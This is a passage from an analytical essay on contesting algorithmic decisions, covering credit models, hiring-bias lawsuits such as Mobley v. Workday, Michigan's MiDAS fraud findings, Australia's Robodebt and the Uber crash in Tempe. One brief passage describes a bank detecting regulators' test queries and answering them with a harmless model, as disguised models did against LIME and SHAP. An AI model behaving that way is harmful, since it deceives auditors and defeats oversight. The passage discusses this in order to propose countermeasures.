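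The cost to a bank of giving way depends on how often the disputed applicants repay. Suppose it earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on one that isn't, so it breaks even when 80% repay. If it lends to 100 people like Nora and 78 repay, it earns $39,000 and loses $44,000, a net loss of $50 per loan. A bank might reasonably accept that loss so that those 78 people get loans, but refusing would still follow its own rule.

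Overturning a refusal whenever at least one model favors approval also makes the outcome depend on how many models the bank trains. About 30% of the Catalan cases were disputed with 78 models, but only about 9% would have been with two. A bank could therefore reduce disputes by training only two models. A rule based on the share of models that favor approval, such as a majority of 100, would avoid this problem.

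*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) discusses other responses, including combining the models' predictions, using the cases where two models disagree to build a better model, and deciding the most uncertain cases at random. In the Catalan data, siding with the person did slightly better than combining the models or picking one at random, on a measure that weights both kinds of error equally. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian anti-discrimination law, notes that there has been little legal discussion of the problem.

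Having a person review the disputed cases seems most sensible. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether arbitrary differences between models' scores affect human decisions. A selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 with each of 19,545 applications. Two similarly accurate models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw. Showing officers the higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

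The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no rule required them to decide by the score. A bank employee who sees only Nora's score and the threshold would probably repeat the refusal.

### Facts the model never saw

Nora has also signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and none of the model's features covers this. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like this *overruling evidence* if including it would move the true probability across the threshold. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

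In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, Yaojun has a specific reason to think he is among the other 5%. He needs to know a fair amount of medicine to make that argument.

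Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that, with perfect models, using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of one half but fails for a threshold like Nora's. Suppose 100 applicants all score 0.88. The bank lends to all of them and 12 default. Then it learns a fact that splits them into 50 people with a 0.78 chance of repaying and 50 with a 0.98 chance. It refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and lends to the other 50, of whom one defaults. The bank now makes 40 wrong decisions instead of 12.

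The bank still makes more money with the extra facts, $22,500 instead of $20,000, because one default costs as much as four good loans bring in. So a bank that cares about its own costs should want those facts, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

Another difficulty with letting applicants supply the facts is that they tend to leave out unfavorable ones. Nora will mention her new job, but probably not her upcoming divorce. If the bank hears only good news, it should give each item less weight than if it had looked for facts itself.

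Reviewing new evidence also takes staff time. Suppose a bank refuses 50,000 people a year and each review takes half an hour. If everyone sent in new facts, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time employees. Stewart expects far fewer submissions, because Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, equal to 4% of the 200 million people who use credit. At that rate the bank would need only 1,000 hours. But most of those 200 million people have nothing to dispute, and someone who has just been refused a loan has a much stronger reason to write in.

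The bank could limit the work by reviewing only cases where the new fact could plausibly close the gap. Nora, at 0.78, would get a review, but someone at 0.30 with the same contract might not. Freiesleben and colleagues are less worried about the expense. They think it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions at all if it can't afford to let people contest them.

### Who won, and what evidence they had

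Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters in practice by collecting 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. A judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a win.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access won 101 of 109, and those without any won 1 of 11. The one win without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Four challengers had received detailed explanations but no other evidence, and all four lost.

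The gap is very large, but Stewart warns against reading it as cause and effect. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people drop weak cases once they have seen the evidence, and companies settle when the evidence looks bad for them. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong. In at least three of the losses, Uber or Lyft drivers clearly lost for another reason. Their contracts required private arbitration, which ended the court case and any chance of getting evidence through it.

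Many of the cases are also very different from Nora's, including actions by federal regulators, an audit of New York City's hiring law and Amazon's decision to scrap a hiring program. Government agencies had access in all their resolved cases. The challengers with the fewest resources won 17 of 23 cases with access and 1 of 9 without. These results are probably a better guide for an individual.

Stewart coded every case alone. After two weeks, he coded 50 of them again and gave the same answer about access in 47. That shows he was consistent but not that he was right, and two cases look doubtful. He counts Loomis as having had no access, although Loomis saw his scores and the answers behind them. He counts CK as having had full access and having won, although the agency never gave her its formula. Swapping the access codes for those two cases would change the totals to 100 of 109 and 2 of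 11.

The paper also counts resolved cases without access inconsistently, giving 11 in the main table, 13 in other tables and 14 in the full list. The gap remains large on any of these counts, but with so few cases, recoding one case changes the success rate by several percentage points.

### A right to rerun your own case

Stewart argues that people should have access to evidence as a matter of fair procedure, even if they don't win as a result. He proposes a right to query the system. Nora would have 30 days after the refusal to ask for access to a test version of the model, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her file. She would get back the score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants, but not the formula. The bank would have to run her queries on the model version it used to refuse her. If it had deleted that version, the presumption would be in her favour.

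Nora would choose the changes herself, which a counterfactual explanation doesn't let her do. She could appeal if her score passed the threshold after a change that shouldn't matter, such as writing her income per year instead of per hour, and the bank would then have to justify the difference. Somebody would still have to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and lenders might argue that hourly workers are riskier.

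People could use 50 queries to game the system. By repeatedly halving the range, Nora could find the income between $0 and $100,000 at which the model would approve her, to the nearest $100, in ten queries. With 50, she could do this for five features. Stewart argues that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs, but Nora doesn't need to map the whole model. Checking her payslips will stop her from lying about her income, but limiting the number of queries won't. For fraud detection, where knowing the threshold is itself dangerous, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

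The bank can cheat too, by recognising test queries and answering them with a harmless model, much as the disguised models did with LIME and SHAP. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

Huang and Grote, who propose a similar right, worry more about privacy. With enough answers, someone can reconstruct a model or work out sensitive information, and a hundred applicants who pooled their queries would have 5,000. A strict limit on queries reduces that risk but makes Nora more likely to run out before she finds the problem. Huang and Grote admit it's hard for her to know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not realise which of her habits is relevant. They suggest giving people a caseworker who knows the system and the law.

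That would make the right more useful and much more expensive. Stewart estimates that the testing systems would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, but this assumes the $5 to $10 it costs to handle an ordinary dispute, which would hardly cover a caseworker's time to read a file.

### What other applicants' files can add

Even with unlimited queries, Nora would learn only how the model treats different versions of her. To find out whether the bank applied its rule equally, she needs to know what happened to other people. If the bank lent to 30 applicants with scores between 0.75 and 0.80, it made exceptions to its threshold, and she can ask why she didn't get one. Stewart lists this kind of comparison among the things that access to evidence should allow.

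Error rates are harder to use against a single refusal. Suppose the bank publishes figures showing that its model underestimates self-employed people more often than employees, and Nora is self-employed. Those figures are a good reason to review her file, but the model may still be right about her.

The figures become much more useful when they show how much a particular fact should count. The bank has no feature for Nora's new job, but it may have records of borrowers who had just moved to better-paid work. Suppose it once lent to 200 such people with scores around 0.78, as an experiment, and 176 (88%) repaid. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 83% and 92%, which is above the threshold. Nora's contract shows that she belongs to this group, so it should change the decision. If the experiment had covered only 20 people and 18 had repaid, the true rate could be from about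 70% to 97%, and the bank could reasonably still refuse her.

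## Job rejections, fraud findings and debts where many people share one fault

Nora could contest her refusal while knowing very little about the bank's other customers. But when one rule or formula decides thousands of cases, a single mistake in it can harm people who each see only their own letter. Someone has to discover the mistake, find the people it affected and work out what each of them lost. Evidence that helps with one of these tasks often doesn't help with the others.

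### Two applications with different birth dates

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, sued the company. The EEOC (2022) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject older applicants automatically, and that more than 200 people had lost the chance of a job this way. The cutoff was 55 for women and 60 for men.

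According to the trade news site HR Dive, the agency's complaint describes how one applicant exposed the rule. She applied with her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she reapplied, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

The woman's two applications were a simple and very good experiment. Something else could have changed overnight, such as the number of vacancies, but that would be unlikely to turn an instant rejection into an interview. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also credits the two applications with revealing the discrimination, but Stewart writes that it was discoverable from patterns in the company's output across many applicants. Such patterns may well have helped later, because the experiment could not show where the cutoff lay, that men had a different one, or who else the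 software had turned away. Finding that out required the company's records or its code.

No court ruled on the allegations. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to argue first about whether tutors were employees, and then to examine the rejected applications. They settled in August 2023, before reaching the second stage. iTutorGroup paid $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 per person, and denied the allegations.

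The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) bars the company from asking American applicants for their date of birth before it offers them a job. Without that date, the company cannot apply its old rule. But a new rule would be harder to detect, because a company could still estimate ages from graduation years, and an applicant would no longer know which entry to change.

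Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the software in this case, as the EEOC described it, only compared a birth date with a cutoff. Two applications were therefore enough, but they would not have been for a language model whose answers vary from run to run. Many reports nevertheless called this the first case about discrimination by AI.

### How 410 sound rejections can hide a fault

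A fault can also be impossible to detect by examining any one case. Suppose an employer's software scores résumés and picks which applicants get an interview.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Interviews | 300 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

The older group's selection rate is 0.60 times the younger group's (18% divided by 30%). American agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*.

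Ruth, who is 52, is one of the 410 older people who didn't get an interview. The software gave her 61 points, and the cutoff was 65. She lost points because her résumé doesn't mention a program that the job advertisement asks for. An auditor who reads her file will find that all of this is true and see nothing wrong. Changing her date of birth and rerunning the software doesn't change her score, because the software never sees her date of birth.

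But if the employer had selected older applicants at the younger group's rate, 150 of them would have got interviews instead of 90. Perhaps the software gives too much weight to the names of recent programs and too little to twenty years of experience. An auditor would have to look at many files together to suspect this.

The formula for the probability of causation shows how weak Ruth's own case is. If the older applicants were as well qualified as the younger ones, there is a 15% (60 of the 410) to 37% (150 of the 410) chance that she would have got an interview if the younger group's rate had applied to her. The employer could truthfully tell each of the 410 that she would probably have missed out anyway. Yet at least 60 of them would have got an interview at the younger group's rate. Disparate impact law deals with this by letting people challenge the practice without first identifying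 those applicants.

The number of applicants also matters. A gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance less than one time in a million. With the same selection rates but only 100 younger and 50 older applicants, it would arise roughly one time in nine, so an auditor should look for more data before accusing anyone.

Even a large and reliable gap doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law. In an age case, the employer can argue that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. If the job requires the program missing from Ruth's résumé, that argument could be a good one.

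### Derek Mobley and the software of many employers

The biggest legal test of these ideas is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Workday sells recruiting software, and more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and got none of them (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody had read the applications.

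Mobley's 100 rejections are hard to interpret on their own. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received over 356 million applications through the company's system in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But someone who applied for popular jobs, with a 2% chance at each, would have about a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections even without discrimination. Among millions of applicants, many must have a record like Mobley's. To show that the software was at fault, he has to compare how different groups of applicants fared.

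Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim in a collective action. She thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday had objected that it doesn't reject anyone. Lin replied that a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire, as Mealey's reports in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

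In March 2026 Lin confirmed that the federal law on age discrimination lets job applicants, not only employees, bring claims of disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. This is a private lawsuit, so it doesn't depend on the federal agencies, which President Trump ordered in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law.

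Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the November filings, where much of the argument is about evidence. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. If that's right, the gap is serious, because the table above needs a selection rate for each of the two age groups and the plaintiffs could not calculate either. Asking the 15,000 for their ages would not be enough, because a selection rate also depends on the people who got the jobs. Workday has tested its software for bias, but in a ruling reported on 1 June a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

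Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. People belong in the collective only if the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and a company can use Workday with those features switched off. To show that the features were used on a particular person, the plaintiffs would need the employer's settings and the log of that person's application. The Austrian mail-order customer lacked similar evidence.

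Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over job rejections will mostly have been turned down everywhere. A fair comparison would include all applicants, even the successful ones, and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger people is larger at the 112 employers than at the others. If the gap were the same, that would help Workday a great deal.

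There may also be no single fault. Two companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge and trained them on different data. A selection rate calculated over all three could hide one bad feature or make the good ones look bad, so it seems best to start with separate figures for each.

### A death sentence and 2,000 other cases

Courts sometimes accept that a pattern is real but refuse to apply it to an individual case. In 1978 a Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers later relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by the law professor David Baldus and colleagues. Defendants received the death penalty in 11% of cases with a white victim and 1% of those with a Black victim. After the researchers allowed for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as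 high when the victim was white.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the US Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that the study was not enough to prove this.

In his dissent, Justice William Brennan looked at cases about as serious as McCleskey's, in which juries had a real choice of sentence. Juries imposed the death penalty in 34% of those with a white victim and 14% of those with a Black victim. So nearly 59% of the defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person in these cases would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. This figure is also the lower limit of the probability of causation, 1 − 14/34. If the study had allowed for everything relevant, it was more likely than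 not that McCleskey would have avoided a death sentence if his victim had been Black.

It is uncomfortable that Ruth can join a claim when the statistics imply at most a 37% chance that she lost anything, while McCleskey lost his case with a corresponding chance of at least 59%. One reason is that he relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which, unlike a claim of disparate impact, requires proof that somebody intended to discriminate.

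Powell also thought statistics were a poor guide to what a jury had done, because every jury has different members and weighs innumerable facts about the defendant and the crime. He contrasted this with hiring and the selection of jurors, where the Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination because fewer people and fewer considerations were involved. This part of his argument has much less force against software such as a credit model, since one model may score all 1,500 applicants in the same way, and an auditor can rerun it.

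Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. That year Powell, who had retired, told his biographer that he would now vote the other way.

### Testing every hiring decision for bias

New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports selection rates and their ratios, but an employer that gets a bad ratio still doesn't know whose applications to reconsider. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a way to find those applicants.

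The auditor runs the employer's software twice on each application. The second time, protected traits such as sex and race, and any close proxies for them, take the values of the favoured group. The difference is

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where x is the real application, x′ the altered one and s the score. If Δ is −12, the protected traits cost the applicant 12 points. The audit flags the case if the decision changes as well, and calls the applicant harmed if she would have advanced with the altered application.

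Barach had no access to commercial hiring software or hiring data. The main test instead used a model trained on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and treated a "yes" as advancing to the next stage of hiring. The model advanced women at 8% of the rate for men. Among 14,653 people, the protected traits changed 8% of the decisions, and about 130 people (0.9%) were harmed. A similar test on the COMPAS data flagged 2.7% of decisions.

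Few of the changed decisions harmed anyone, which is odd because treating people as members of the favoured group should rarely cost them a place. Age probably explains this. The audit counts people of 40 or over as disadvantaged, but in census data they tend to earn more than younger people, so a model of income is a questionable stand-in for an employer who prefers the young.

Barach counts applicants as harmed if their rejection changes in this test. By that definition, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the harmed applicants, while reviewing people because they belong to a disadvantaged group would find only 6%. But an auditor who has run the test can already list all 130 harmed applicants and does not need the review to find them. To show that the test finds real discrimination, someone would have to try it on cases where other evidence had already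 established who was discriminated against.

The explanations also need improvement. In Barach's example, a rejected applicant scored 28.1 points and would have scored 66.3 with the altered application. The explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to her being a woman, 7.2 to the age feature and 4.5 to race, which leaves about 17 of the 38 points unexplained. The scores come from the real model, but the explanation comes from a simpler formula fitted to it, much as in LIME, so someone contesting the rejection would do better to cite the two scores.

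Barach reports that reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45 and for race from 0.39 to 0.58, both still far below 0.80. Most of the remaining gap comes from features such as education and working hours, which the audit treats as legitimate but which differ between the groups. Ruth's case has the same problem, since her age was never an input.

Workday says its tools don't use or even identify race, age or disability. If so, an auditor would have to alter proxies for them. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The auditor could easily replace it with a similar college that isn't historically Black, rerun the software, and do the same for many other graduates. Age is harder to test this way because thirty years of experience is a qualification as well as a very good proxy for being over 40.

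### Michigan's 93%

In hiring, there may be no agreed answer to who deserved the job. A state can check a finding of fraud, because the person either lied to get benefits or did not. Michigan did so after its unemployment agency had spent two years making fraud findings by computer.

The system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between what people had claimed and what their employers had reported. It created some of these discrepancies itself, because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS could spread the total evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March then seemed to have done both at once. MiDAS sent people it flagged a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using. Those who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. The agency demanded the benefits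 back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

When the agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, it concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud.

An agency with that figure should immediately stop collecting money on all such findings and reopen them, even before it can explain any of them. Out of every 100 people, a pause spares about 93 who committed no fraud and delays payment from about 7 who did. Continuing to collect would make sense only if delaying one justified collection were more than 13 times as bad as continuing an unjustified one. But a delay costs the state some interest, while an unjustified collection can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

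With an error rate this high, even a small review would have supported the same conclusion. If 100 findings picked at random had contained 93 errors, the true rate would very probably have been between 86% and 97%. A few officials could have checked 100 files within weeks of the system's launch.

How the agency picked the files matters more, because the first ones it reviewed might have been unusually bad. They were a little worse than average. By the end of the review, the agency had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The employees clearly helped, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations and seems enough to justify a pause. If the rate had been 1%, the agency could reasonably have kept the findings in force and handled appeals one by one.

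Explaining each fraud finding would have achieved very little. For many of them, the true explanation was that the person had not answered a questionnaire, which has almost nothing to do with whether they committed fraud.

The agency did need individual evidence to decide the reopened cases, because it could not use the 93% figure to identify which people belonged to the other 7%. A finding of "no fraud" also does not mean that a person owed nothing. Someone who had misread the form might have received $300 too much and have to repay it, without the penalty. People's losses from the accusations also varied enormously. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of those it had wrongly accused.

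### Robodebt and the seasonal worker

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a programme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had failed to report earnings while receiving benefits. The tax office knew what each person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Where the welfare agency lacked fortnightly figures, it used the same arithmetic across the country, dividing a person's annual income evenly between fortnights and treating the result as what they had earned in each one.

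Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. Mia picks fruit for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. For the other half she has no work and receives the full benefit. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, she should have lost A$450 of her benefit each fortnight (half of A$900). Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850, and the agency bills her for it.

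Tom and Ben also earned A$26,000 and received the full benefit for 13 fortnights, but they worked while receiving it and didn't report their pay.

| | Mia | Tom | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$2,000 |
| Pay per fortnight off benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Bill from averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
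| Actually owed | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$7,800 |

The bill is right for Tom, too low for Ben and entirely wrong for Mia, and nothing in the annual figure distinguishes them. The figure would have been the same whichever months Mia had worked, so it also fails the sensitivity test that some philosophers apply to evidence in court. Her payslips would settle the question in minutes. But the agency left it to her to find them, sometimes for jobs she had left years before, and used the average if she didn't.

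The agency billed Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, more than A$2,700 and took her tax refund towards it. After she sued the government in the Federal Court, the agency obtained details of her actual earnings, which showed that she owed A$1.48.

In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared that Amato's debt had no valid basis. The law measured income by the fortnight, so an official could not conclude from an average alone that somebody owed money. This reasoning applied to every debt based on an average, including Tom's, although his bill happened to be correct. It required no error rate, because averaging would have been unlawful even if most of the bills had been right. Michigan's findings, by contrast, collapsed because most of them were false.

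The government could therefore deal with all the debts at once. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million, covering 470,000 debts that rested wholly or partly on averages, without first collecting payslips for each one. Refunding everyone meant returning money to people like Tom, but that seems fair because the government had made the mistake and the recipients could not easily have discovered it.

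None of this changed what anyone had actually earned. Before and after the ruling, an official could have worked out the correct debt for Mia, Tom or Ben only from records of their pay in each fortnight.

The government also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. Dividing such a sum fairly takes evidence about each person again, since someone who repaid A$200 in instalments has a much smaller claim than someone who lost a whole tax refund while out of work.

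## Reconstructing the Uber test car crash in Tempe

Mia's payslips could have settled her Robodebt bill in minutes. Explaining a self-driving car's mistake takes much more evidence, because the software recalculates what is around the car many times a second. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber had recorded the software's calculations, so investigators could work out why the car had not stopped.

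They came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent others. It doesn't decide who is legally at fault, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash down to fractions of a second.

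### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. An employee, the *operator*, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to detect objects. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

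| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
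| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that kind usually move. Whenever the software changed Herzberg's label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Several seconds of tracking would have shown her moving steadily across the road, but the software never had more than about a second to use. After each new label she seemed to be standing still, and if the label lasted a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

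Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second.

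When the one-second delay ended, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing only the delay would probably not have saved her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as the road allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car just short of her or at least made the impact much slower. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

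### What the operator was doing

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for notes about the drive, but the tablet's log contained no such activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Footage from a camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

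The video of the road could have misled anyone judging the safety driver. Herzberg becomes visible on it only about 2 seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing near the site with a bicycle, wearing dark clothes similar to Herzberg's. The person driving could see the officer from 637 feet away.

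The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That seems cautious, because it assumes that braking had to start about 2 seconds before impact, the time the car needed to stop. A car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so the operator could have braked later and still stopped short of her.

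### Why the investigators did not need LIME or SHAP

Uber's logs recorded the label, the predicted path and the planned movement at each moment, and the company explained the design rules that connected them. So investigators could trace the mistake step by step, as people investigating an AI agent try to do with its logs.

An attribution method applied to the car's last command might have shown that the latest lidar readings mattered most. It would not have revealed the main fault, because the software had already discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and they were no longer an input. Attribution might have helped explain why the software classified her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next, but the NTSB's account doesn't depend on that explanation.

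Most of this evidence came from Uber, which had an interest in the outcome. The investigators compared Uber's speed data with data from Volvo's recorders in the car and found them consistent. They could not check the labels this way, because Uber's system switched off Volvo's pedestrian detection whenever it was driving.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so this doesn't show which change would have been enough to prevent the crash.

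Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is more convincing. Thatcham drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

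### The causes the board named

Several changes could each have saved Herzberg, so singling out one factor as "the cause" is partly a choice. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

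Putting the operator first is a little odd, since the NTSB also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation. A more conscientious operator might have saved Herzberg, but Uber would still have relied on hundreds of people to do a job that people do badly. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely watched the footage, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

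The board recommended that Uber finish setting up a system for managing safety risks. It wanted Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, to require that each application include a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety reports from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate those reports.

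### Why Uber's accident figures looked harmless

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two others, passing pedestrians vandalised the car. The test car hit a bent post in one of the remaining incidents and a parked car in the other. Nobody could have learned from these figures that the software discarded its record of a person's movements whenever it changed how it classified that person.

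Other counts might have exposed the fault. Operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber could have searched its logs for those people and checked how often the system changed their labels. But Uber would have had to suspect a fault like this one to know what to count.

### How many miles without a death are enough?

A city deciding whether to allow a fleet of robotaxis can learn from the Tempe crash that a particular fault makes cars dangerous, which may be enough reason to stop them, but not whether a fleet without that fault is safe. One death also doesn't show that a fleet is worse than human drivers, since 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To compare the fleet with human drivers, the city needs deaths per mile for both.

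Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

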